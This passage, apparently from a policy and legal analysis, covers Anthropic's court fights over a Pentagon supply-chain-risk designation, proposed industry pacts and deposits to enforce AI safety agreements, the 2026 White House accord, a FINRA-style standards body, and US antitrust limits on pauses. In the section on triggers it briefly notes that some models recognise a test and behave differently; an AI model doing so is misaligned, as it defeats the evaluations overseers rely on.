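Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March because the government had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. Hegseth also had no legal power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

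The government's conduct weakened its argument that it feared sabotage. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, his under secretary, Emil Michael, told Amodei in an email about a contract that they were "very close". In April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

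The D.C. Circuit reached a different result under the second law. In April it refused to suspend that designation, comparing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the dangers of interfering in military procurement during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law the government used | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
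| Who can be a supply chain risk | An "adversary" who might sabotage a system | "Any person", even without hostile intent |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | The government's measures were unlawful | The designation was lawful |

Much of the difference comes from the wording of the two laws. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not dispute that Anthropic had acted without malice. It thought Hegseth could reasonably worry that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and lead to deaths. The dissenting judge thought that the second law required malicious intent too. The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply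 Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority saw no connection between the designation and Anthropic's public advocacy.

The California injunction still protects Anthropic from the wider ban. The Defense Department can continue to exclude Anthropic's products from defence contracts, though contractors do not have to remove them until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed to win only one of the cases to create risks for everyone who uses Anthropic's models in federal work.

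Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive branch.

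### Whether a pact could have changed the outcome

Hegseth's bargaining position depended on Anthropic's rivals. He told Amodei in February that Claude, Anthropic's model, had "exquisite capabilities", but that the Department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. If OpenAI, Google and Musk's xAI had already promised not to replace a developer that the government blacklisted for keeping a safety commitment, the Department would have had to give up the most capable models or reach an agreement with Anthropic.

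There is some evidence that a joint defence would have mattered. The threat to use the Defense Production Act, the emails after the designation and the later interest in Mythos suggest that officials wanted Anthropic's models. The direct cost to rivals would also have been fairly small. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, much less than the billions it feared losing through the wider ban.

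But rivals would have had to consider that wider ban too, because if the government could blacklist Anthropic, it could threaten to blacklist every member of the pact. The guild model doesn't include this kind of threat. Its merchants could stay at home, beyond the ruler's reach, and their home towns supported the embargo. American developers live under the government they would be defying, and it could have tried to compel them to supply their models.

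The pact would also have needed a way to stop members from making separate deals. OpenAI gained a customer by making its own deal, much as Cologne would have gained by accepting Bruges's offer in 1358. But Cologne risked permanent exclusion from the Hansa if it accepted. AI companies face no comparable penalty from one another, although members could put down deposits and forfeit them for breaking the pact. The deposits would have to be in place well before any dispute, since Anthropic had only three days between Hegseth's ultimatum and the deadline.

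A pact would therefore probably have made punishing Anthropic more damaging for the government, but it might not have prevented the punishment. A pact seems even less likely to have made the government accept Anthropic's two limits, because Hegseth had required all AI contracts to allow unrestricted use.

A joint legal defence fund looks more practical than an embargo. The California court blocked the ban within four weeks, before most of the feared losses could occur. Anthropic could afford to fight two cases at once, but a smaller developer might have given in. Members of a fund could pay for lawyers and promise to file briefs for any member the government punished, as the Rutgers senate proposed for universities. They could keep competing for government business, so they would give up much less than under an embargo. The fund would also protect them less, since a lawsuit cannot force the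 government to renew a contract and may fail, as Anthropic's second case has so far.

### The government's case against a joint refusal

In the government's view, Anthropic was trying to control military decisions that belong to elected leaders. Hegseth accused it of seeking "veto power" over operations. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarises the brief that the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute filed in support of the government. The institute argues that officials accountable to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

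Part of this argument is weak when applied to Anthropic alone. The company could not shut down or change a model that the Department had already installed, or see how the Department used it. Its limits existed only in the contract, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. Lin also made clear that the Department was free to choose any AI vendor.

The argument is much stronger against a pact. When one developer refuses a contract, the government can go to another, so the refusal decides only what that developer sells. If all the leading developers refuse together, the government may have no other supplier, and a few executives whom voters cannot remove have in effect made military policy for the whole country. The same pact could also protect a bad cause. People who admire Anthropic's two limits might object if developers next agreed to withhold their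 models until the government dropped an investigation into them.

Developers could reply that a law does not settle every moral question, and that a company should be free to refuse work it considers dangerous. This is a better argument for letting each company refuse on its own than for letting companies agree to deny the government every alternative.

A narrower pact could leave the government free to choose its supplier and apply only when it punishes a company. If the Department ended Anthropic's contract and hired OpenAI, the other members would do nothing. If it also forbade contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic, the members would decline to take over the customers Anthropic lost as a result. A court's finding of unlawful retaliation would be the safest trigger, because the companies would not be judging a dispute in which they had an interest. However, even a preliminary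 ruling took four weeks in Anthropic's case, and the two courts later disagreed about whether the government had retaliated.

Such a pact would still be an agreement among competitors to turn customers away, which US antitrust law often treats as an illegal boycott. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against trial lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had agreed to refuse court-appointed work until the city paid them more.

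## Making a protective agreement hold

A promise to pause, pay a rival or turn away a customer is hardest to keep when breaking it would earn the most. To hold, an agreement needs a trigger that members can measure, a verifier to check what they did, a judge to settle disputes, a penalty larger than the gain from cheating, and rules for leaving the agreement and for resuming work.

### Triggers

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is probably the easiest trigger to measure. A developer can calculate it by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they reach and the length of the run. If 100,000 chips can each do 10¹⁵ calculations a second and run at 40% of that speed for 90 days, the total is about 3 × 10²⁶. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

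| Trigger | What a developer can measure now | What it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chips, running time and electricity | One large run divided into several "experiments" |
| Release date | The day customers get access | Use inside the company, or early access for a few customers |
| Evaluation result | Scores on tests for dangerous capabilities | Half-hearted testing, or bad results from earlier attempts |
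| Use of a new model in research | Logs of which models engineers used | Work on systems that keep no logs |

Compute is a poor measure of danger, and better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Evaluations measure danger more directly, but their results are easier to dispute, especially since some models can recognise a test and behave differently. An agreement could use both. A developer whose run exceeded a compute threshold would have to test the model, and stop if the results were bad.

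People can disagree even about when a model was released. In March 2025, Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing its usual safety report, explaining that it considered the release experimental.

Relative triggers have a different weakness. In 2023, the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the first seven companies limited the commitments to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier. A company could match its strongest rival's model without triggering the commitments. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. This still left out any slightly weaker model the company released afterwards.

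### Verifiers and judges

Embedded evaluators could check most of these triggers. But an evaluator that depends on one developer for its fees risks losing the contract if it reports bad news. Members could instead pay into a common fund, and a trustee could assign and rotate the evaluators. To protect trade secrets, an evaluator could tell rivals only whether a developer had complied, and show the evidence only to the judge.

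Records from outside a company would make cheating harder. Electricity use shows whether a data centre's chips are busy, though not whether they are training a model or serving customers. Cloud providers' bills and chip suppliers' delivery records could reveal computing power that the company had not declared.

The judge has to rule quickly. In the Bangladesh arbitrations, the unions waited until the following year just to learn that the arbitrators would hear their claims. By then, a 60-day pause would have long since ended. Developers could appoint a standing panel in advance that includes technical experts and gives a provisional ruling within a week and a full one later. Developers would keep their promises during that week, since otherwise any member could escape them by making an accusation. Arbitration also helps with foreign members, because more than 170 countries, including China,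 have signed a convention under which their courts enforce foreign arbitration awards.

### How large a deposit must be

Suppose a developer has promised to pause training for two months and could gain $400 million by secretly continuing. It has left a deposit with a trustee and will lose all of it if the verifier catches it and proves the breach. Write G for the gain, D for the deposit and p for the probability of being caught. On average, cheating earns the developer

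G − pD

more than keeping its promise. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

D ≥ G / p.

This assumes that the developer cares only about its average profit, keeps the gain even if caught and faces no other punishment. If the judge could also take away the gain, for example by making the developer delete the secretly trained model, the developer would keep G only if it wasn't caught, and the deposit would need to be only (1 − p)G / p.

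| Probability of being caught | Deposit if the cheat keeps its gain | Deposit if the cheat loses its gain when caught |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $500 million | $100 million |
| 50% | $800 million | $400 million |
| 20% | $2 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 10% | $4 billion | $3.6 billion |

Better verification is usually cheaper than a larger deposit. Raising the probability of detection from 20% to 80% frees $1.5 billion of the developer's capital. The deposit of 26 in the two-company model was enough only because the companies always caught cheats. If they caught only half of the cheats, the deposit would have to be at least 50.

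Verifiers can also penalize an honest developer by mistake. If an honest developer has a 5% chance of losing its deposit, the formula becomes D ≥ G / (p − 0.05). At a 50% chance of detection, the required deposit rises from $800 million to about $889 million, and an honest developer's expected loss is about $44 million. That expected loss is a strong reason to allow an appeal before the trustee pays anyone.

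Deposits work for short pauses with moderate stakes. If a breach had a 50% chance of being detected, a developer that expected a secret breakthrough to be worth $100 billion would need to deposit $200 billion, which few companies could raise. With stakes that high, an agreement would have to rely on catching the breach early enough to undo it.

### Other sanctions

| Sanction | Advantage | Weakness |
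|---|---|---|
| Deposit held by a trustee | The money is available before anyone cheats | It ties up capital |
| Agreed damages | Members keep their capital until a breach | The others may have to sue, and the cheat may be unable to pay |
| Expulsion | It is cheap and quick | It releases the cheat from its duties |
| Publication | Customers, investors and regulators can all react | They may not care |

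Agreed damages, a sum that members fix in advance, also have a legal problem. American courts generally enforce such a sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the harm from a breach, and treat a larger one as an unlawful penalty. The deposit formula is based instead on the cheat's gain and the chance of catching it, so it can produce a sum larger than the harm. If a breach cost rivals $300 million, a court might refuse to enforce damages of $800 million, even if deterrence required that much. Calling the money a deposit would not necessarily avoid this rule, although the cheat would then have to sue to get it back. English courts are more flexible and ask whether the sum is out of proportion to any legitimate interest in having the promise kept, so the choice of law could matter a good deal.

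Expulsion hurts only if membership is valuable, as it is for reactor owners, whose insurance can depend on their standing in the industry's peer review. If losing membership would cost the developer in the example $150 million and bad publicity another $50 million, the deposit could fall from $800 million to $600 million.

### Leaving and starting again

A member that can leave at once can prepare a large training run, resign and start it the next day. A notice period prevents this only if the member's duties and inspections continue throughout. The trustee should also keep the deposit for some months after a member leaves, because evidence of cheating may appear late. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice of withdrawal, and North Korea gave notice in 2003 after building up a nuclear programme as a member.

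Rules for restarting work are harder to get right. If every member must agree, a developer that is behind can delay the leaders by refusing. If work restarts on a fixed date, a developer can wait for it without doing any safety work. A reasonable compromise is a fixed date that an independent evaluator can postpone, up to a limit, by showing that a particular danger remains.

Members must also decide whether to restart together. If each resumes when its own safety work passes, those who finish quickly are rewarded, but slower members face the competitive penalty the agreement was supposed to remove. Making everyone wait for the slowest member avoids that penalty but gives that member little reason to hurry.

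### Whether directors may sign

Many large American companies, including Alphabet and Meta, are incorporated in Delaware, whose law requires directors to promote the company's value for its shareholders. Courts rarely overrule directors who were well informed, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. A board can therefore defend a lawful safety agreement as a way to avoid a ruinous accident or keep customers' trust. A commitment to pause only if rivals do is easier to defend than a unilateral pause.

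Directors have less legal discretion if they admit that they are sacrificing shareholders' interests for the public. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge struck down a takeover defence that the directors of Craigslist, a classified advertising website, had justified as protecting its culture of community service. He held that directors of a for-profit company must try to increase its value for shareholders.

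Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public benefit and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Their boards can therefore openly accept lower profits for the sake of safety. OpenAI's directors have an even clearer duty on safety and security questions, where terms the company agreed with Delaware's attorney general in 2025 require them to consider only its mission.

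This status allows directors to sign, but nobody outside the company can use it to force them to. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Directors of any company must also retain some of their own judgement. An agreement that let outsiders stop all development indefinitely would invite a lawsuit, while one with a defined trigger, a maximum length and a way out looks more like an ordinary long-term contract.

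### What voluntary programmes have achieved

The best-known test of an agreement without sanctions comes from the chemical industry. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the American industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that its members had to follow. For years the association neither required outside audits nor punished members that ignored the codes.

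*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. It used the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the government, adjusted for each plant's size and industry. Members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies with relatively high emissions were also more likely to join, which looks like adverse selection. The study doesn't prove that Responsible Care made any company dirtier, because companies that joined may have differed in ways the data did not capture.

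Two later studies by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) found that the programme raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants, but cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69%. One plausible explanation is that accidents are expensive and obvious, so a company gains from preventing them even if nobody enforces the code. If so, voluntary AI agreements should be better at preventing embarrassing failures than at enforcing costly restraint that outsiders barely notice, such as a pause.

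AI companies have kept their promises unevenly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had met the 2023 commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company may protect its weights well without saying so publicly, so these scores measure disclosure better than conduct. Rivals deciding whether to keep their own promises would also have difficulty telling whether other companies had kept theirs.

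At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. More companies signed later, and twelve had published frameworks by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises over Gemini 2.5 Pro, but nobody had the authority to rule on the complaint or impose a sanction.

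### The White House accord

In the one-page White House accord of 29 September 2026, each of the six companies promised internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its board to oversee the work. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the aim that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

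| Part | In the accord | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Monitoring throughout training and deployment, but no event that requires a halt | Minimum standards for controls due by 31 January 2027 |
| Verifier | An outside auditor or evaluator for each company | Companies to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 |
| Judge | None, only a committee of each company's own board | Committees to aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |
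| Sanction | None | None announced |
| Exit and resumption | No rules | None announced |

The verifier is the most developed part, but still vague. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the signatories did not name the auditors or settle what they must test. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* supports letting companies choose an auditor without government licensing, because this avoids rigid rules. But that freedom also lets a company pick a lenient auditor, and two companies could pass audits that tested quite different things.

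CNA reported that at the meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to announce by the end of the month how they would put technical controls in place. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), they acknowledged the need for auditing standards and will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum. Common standards would fix much of the problem with auditors if they were in place before the audits began.

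The government has not taken on the job of judging compliance. Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials on 4 October, and it had formally adopted its charter by mid-October, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). The force has 120 days, until about the start of February, to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In October, El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing that gave the force a role in enforcing the accord.

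Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it could gain some legal force indirectly. The Cato Institute points out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, might punish a company that publicly promises controls it doesn't have. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) adds that voluntary commitments can come to define reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. Someone injured by an AI system might then cite the accord as evidence that the system's developer was careless.

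Both routes are uncertain. It is hard to prove that a company broke a promise of "robust" controls when nobody has defined "robust". The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also described the developers' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors, according to *Incumbent Advantage*, from the opinion blog AI Central, so he may not be eager to enforce the accord for them. The blog also argues that the signatories already had all four layers of control. If so, signing cost them very little, and the accord did nothing to protect a company that pays for more.

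### A self-regulatory body modelled on finance

A more ambitious proposal would copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Every brokerage firm that deals with the public has to belong to it. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

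Thomas wants Congress to create a similar arrangement for AI. Developers that exceed set thresholds for computing power, revenue and research spending would have to join the Frontier Model Forum, which would gain the power to make binding rules. A new agency would supervise the forum and have final authority over rules and penalties. Small rule changes, such as an updated test, could take effect at once, and larger ones would go through public comment and agency review within months.

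In his example, a developer whose model scores above a threshold on a test for biological risks must submit further test results before release. If it releases the model without them, the Forum can suspend the model and fine the developer. If the Forum does nothing, the agency can sue. The arrangement therefore has a trigger, a verifier, a judge and a sanction. Exit is hardly a problem, because a developer could leave only by giving up frontier AI.

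In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a body modelled on FINRA. Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l'IA* (2026) reports that the most advanced developers would have to submit new models for a safety review before selling them, and that the body could also start a coordinated slowdown. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* reports that Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because testing needs expensive computing power and well-paid experts.

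Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator of this kind that month. By October, Trump had ruled out federal AI regulation. The three companies went ahead without him and are planning a body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Without a law behind it, the Authority could not force anyone to join or bar a developer from the market. Its members would have to create their own sanctions by contract, with deposits and arbitration like those described above.

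Such a body faces the same objection as Amodei's plan, that the leaders would write the rules to suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" and asked who would write the rules and whose interests those rules would protect. His worry has some precedent in finance. In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market kept their profit on each trade high by avoiding quotes in odd eighths of a dollar, and the self-regulatory body that preceded FINRA failed to stop them. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) concludes that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

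Thomas replies that companies can capture any regulator, and that they already influence AI policy through private lobbying. He argues that a supervised body would at least work in public, with independent directors and an agency able to reject self-serving rules. He also argues that compliance costs would not keep out a new frontier developer, which must spend billions on computing power anyway.

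That is a good answer on cost, but rules can exclude competitors in other ways. For example, a requirement that developers be able to withdraw a dangerous model would rule out models that anyone can download and keep. Hassabis's plan to give developers of open models a place on the board would help. So would an independent majority, which the SEC requires of FINRA. If a dozen developers each had a seat, as Thomas suggests, an independent majority would require at least 13 independent directors.

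Most of Thomas's reply depends on the supervising agency, which the companies' own plan leaves out.

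## When US antitrust law forbids these agreements

A contract with deposits and an arbitrator can hold rivals to a promise, but in the United States the promise may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts read the law as forbidding only unreasonable restraints.

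The Justice Department can prosecute flagrant violations as crimes, and executives can go to prison for up to ten years. Customers can sue for three times what they lost. Each company in the agreement is liable for the whole amount and cannot make the others contribute. If a pacing agreement cost subscribers $100 million, a single developer might have to pay all $300 million.

A court would first ask whether the companies had agreed on anything. It would then ask whether the agreement limited what they sold or how fast they improved it, and whether they needed that limit for a legitimate joint activity.

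### Whether there is an agreement

A developer that decides on its own to pause does not violate Section 1. Rivals that see it pause may do the same, if each decides independently. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that customers cannot sue over parallel behaviour alone and must point to facts that suggest an actual agreement.

An agreement can be illegal even if nobody signs it. In the 1930s, a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, listing all eight as recipients. It asked them to make competing cinemas charge at least 25 cents for evening shows and give up double features. The distributors largely complied. Nobody proved that they had discussed the letter with one another, but in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) the Supreme Court found a conspiracy. Each distributor knew that the plan required all of them to take part, and that a distributor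 that complied alone risked losing business.

That reasoning applies closely to conditional commitments, because a developer that signs one slows down only if its rivals do. Separate contracts with a common auditor or insurer may not avoid the problem either, if each developer signs on the understanding that the others will.

Even an offer that nobody accepts can lead to an FTC case. In 2004, Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupon inserts, told investors on a conference call that it would raise its prices and stop pursuing its only rival's customers. It said it would resume the price war if the rival did not do the same. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, under a separate law that does not require an agreement, and Valassis settled in 2006. Anthropic's June 2026 statement about slowing down if others did has a similar form, but it concerned safety instead of prices and set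 no terms.

### Whether it limits output or innovation

Under the per se rule, judges condemn price fixing, the division of markets and bare limits on output without hearing any justification. They assess most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harms and benefits to competition. The customers must first show harm. The companies can then show a benefit, and the customers can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved it. Judges use an intermediate test, the "quick look", when the harm is obvious to anyone with a basic knowledge of economics. The companies must then justify the agreement before the customers have proved any actual harm.

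A pause could easily fall under the per se rule. As Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, a pause is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. He cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output per se.

That case also shows how a limit can avoid the per se rule. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs American college sport, had restricted the number of football games its members could televise. The Supreme Court used the rule of reason because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some rules. The NCAA still lost, since colleges could play football without limiting broadcasts.

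Frontier developers could use the same argument to defend a restriction that a joint project needs. If two of them built a shared testing centre, they might have to agree to keep the test questions out of their training data, but they would not have to agree on when to release their next models. Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes agreeing to slow capability development together from investing jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

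The closest US case on innovation involved pollution controls. In January 1969, the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association. It alleged that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing pollution-control equipment. They shared their patents for free, and none was to announce an advance before the others did. The government also alleged that they had fixed the dates for installing new equipment.

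According to the government, the carmakers agreed in 1964 to tell California that they could not install exhaust controls before the 1967 models. That June the state approved four devices made by other companies. The carmakers then installed their own controls on the 1966 models.

The case ended that autumn in a consent decree, a settlement that a judge approves and can enforce. Without admitting wrongdoing, the carmakers promised not to agree on installation dates or exchange confidential information about pollution controls. They also promised to license their existing patents free of charge.

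Because the case settled, the decree is weak precedent. The carmakers also allegedly delayed a safety improvement, whereas a pacing agreement would delay a product that its makers considered dangerous. But the carmakers could also describe their pact as cooperation for the public good, since sharing patents for free might have spread a useful device faster. Outside suppliers revealed how much time was really necessary, but if all the leading frontier developers slowed down together, there might be nobody left to provide that check.

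### Safety as a defence

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the biggest obstacle for a company that wants to defend a joint slowdown as a safety measure. The society had about 69,000 members, and its code of ethics forbade them to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so the client could not compare prices first. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would push engineers to do shoddy work and endanger the public.

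The trial judge never decided whether this was true, and the Supreme Court held that he didn't have to. Even under the rule of reason, companies must defend an agreement by its effect on competition and cannot argue that competition itself is harmful. The justices called the society's defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". They thought Congress had already decided that competition was beneficial, and that only Congress could make exceptions.

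Frontier developers would therefore gain little by proving that a race is dangerous. Felstead suggests that a court might still be more lenient with them, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside any transaction. This is a plausible argument for a careful pause triggered by independent tests. But the engineers' society lost its case even though a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer.

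Developers would do better to argue that an agreement improves competition. A shared test that customers could understand might let careful developers compete on safety. That argument would support an agreement to run the test and publish the results, but it would hardly support one on how fast to build models.

### Refusing work for a public purpose

A different precedent applies to the joint defence against retaliation, *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). In 1983, about 100 private lawyers in Washington, D.C., did most of the city's court-appointed work for poor defendants. The city paid them $30 an hour for work in court and $20 for work outside it. That September they stopped taking new cases, and within about two weeks the city agreed to raise both rates to $35.

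The lawyers argued that better pay would bring poor defendants better representation, which the Constitution guarantees. The Supreme Court applied the per se rule anyway because, whatever their motives, the lawyers were competitors who had agreed to withhold their services until their customer paid them more.

The lawyers also argued that free speech protected their boycott. They relied on a 1982 decision protecting Black residents of a Mississippi town who had boycotted white merchants to demand equal treatment. The justices distinguished the two boycotts because the residents had sought no commercial advantage, while the lawyers would personally collect the higher fees.

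AI companies that refused to replace Anthropic at the Defense Department could say that they wanted to end unlawful punishment, not to earn more. They would still have a commercial interest, because a successful refusal might win all of them better contract terms. *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) suggests that a court might consider their justification. The dentists had jointly refused to send patients' X-rays to insurers, claiming that insurers would misuse them and patients would get worse care. The Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule but still ruled against the dentists.

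A shared fund for lawyers carries much less antitrust risk. The Supreme Court has interpreted the Sherman Act to allow competitors to petition the government together, even for a law that would help them and hurt everyone else. This protection generally covers lobbying and genuine lawsuits, but it does not cover a boycott that companies use as leverage.

### The grocers' revenue-sharing agreement

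The closest precedent for a compensation pool is *California v. Safeway*. A full panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided the case in 2011. In 2003, the Albertsons, Ralphs and Vons supermarket chains were negotiating with their workers' union in Southern California. They expected the union to strike one chain at a time, the tactic that had led the airlines to create their Mutual Aid Pact. They signed the Mutual Strike Assistance Agreement with a fourth chain, Food 4 Less.

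Under the agreement, if the union struck one of the three chains, the others would lock out their own union workers within 48 hours. During the dispute and for two weeks afterward, any of the four chains that took more than its historical share of their combined sales would also pay the others 15% of the excess.

Suppose, to simplify, that three chains normally have equal sales. During a strike their weekly sales are $60 million, $60 million and $120 million. The third chain's historical share of the combined $240 million is $80 million, so its excess is $40 million. It pays 15% of that, or $6 million, and each of the other two receives $3 million.

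This formula uses past shares of actual sales, so it doesn't need the forecast that would cause so much trouble in a pool of AI developers. It works well only if those shares were stable. Otherwise, a developer that was already gaining on its rivals before a halt would have to pay for growth that the halt did not cause.

The union struck Vons on 11 October 2003, and Albertsons and Ralphs locked out their workers. The dispute lasted about four and a half months. The union removed its pickets from Ralphs early on, which encouraged shoppers to go there. Ralphs eventually paid the other chains about $146 million. At 15% of excess sales, that implies excess sales of nearly $1 billion.

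California sued in February 2004, arguing that the revenue sharing violated Section 1. The chains replied that labour law protected it. Courts exempt some joint conduct by employers from antitrust law, because collective bargaining would otherwise be impossible. In 1996 the Supreme Court applied this exemption to American football clubs that jointly imposed a wage after talks with the players failed.

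The Ninth Circuit refused to extend the exemption to the grocers because employers do not need to share revenue to bargain, and the agreement governed revenue from grocery sales rather than wages or working conditions. The agreement might also harm shoppers, who had no part in the dispute. The Second Circuit had been more lenient towards the railroads' strike insurance, but that plan covered fixed costs rather than transferring a rival's gains.

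California then had to show that the agreement was illegal, and it had chosen to argue only for the per se rule or a quick look. In 1969 the Supreme Court had condemned two newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, that pooled their profits, but they had also fixed prices together. The grocers' arrangement was new to the judges, and most of them thought its effects too uncertain to condemn without a full inquiry, for two main reasons:

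- The agreement would end soon after the dispute, on a date nobody could predict. A chain that raised its prices in the meantime risked losing customers for good.
- Other supermarkets in the region were outside the agreement. They could take customers from any member that stopped competing.

The state's worry was nevertheless reasonable. If the third chain in the example earned $20 on an extra $100 of sales taken from another member, it would have to give up $15 of that, so it would have little reason to cut prices to win those sales. If the sales came from an outsider, the members' combined sales would also rise, so the chain would pay only $10.

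The grocers won, but the judges did not declare their agreement lawful. California had agreed not to argue the full rule of reason, so no court measured the effect on prices. A later plaintiff could challenge a similar agreement with better evidence.

A pool for frontier developers would have some of the grocers' advantages if each halt was short and a strong rival stayed outside. Leaving a rival outside would make the pool easier to defend in court but less effective economically, because the rival would keep part of the windfall. A permanent pool that included every leading developer would be much more like the Tucson newspapers' agreement.

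The pool would also pay a company for keeping a product off the market, which is riskier than insuring it against a strike. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), a company that prepared law graduates for the bar exam left the Georgia market to its only real rival. In return, the rival paid the company $100 for every student it enrolled there and 40% of revenue above $350 per student. The price of the course rose from $150 to over $400, and the Supreme Court held that the agreement was illegal per se.

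Without limits, a safety pool's payments could look like payments for surrendering a market. To avoid this, the pool could pay only for temporary halts that an independent evaluator has found necessary. It should also let the halted developer return as soon as the evaluator approves.

### The lawsuit over pacing

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal district court for Northern California. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is a proposed class action. Arab 48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026) reports that the class would include individual subscribers in the United States who bought ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini from 12 September onwards.

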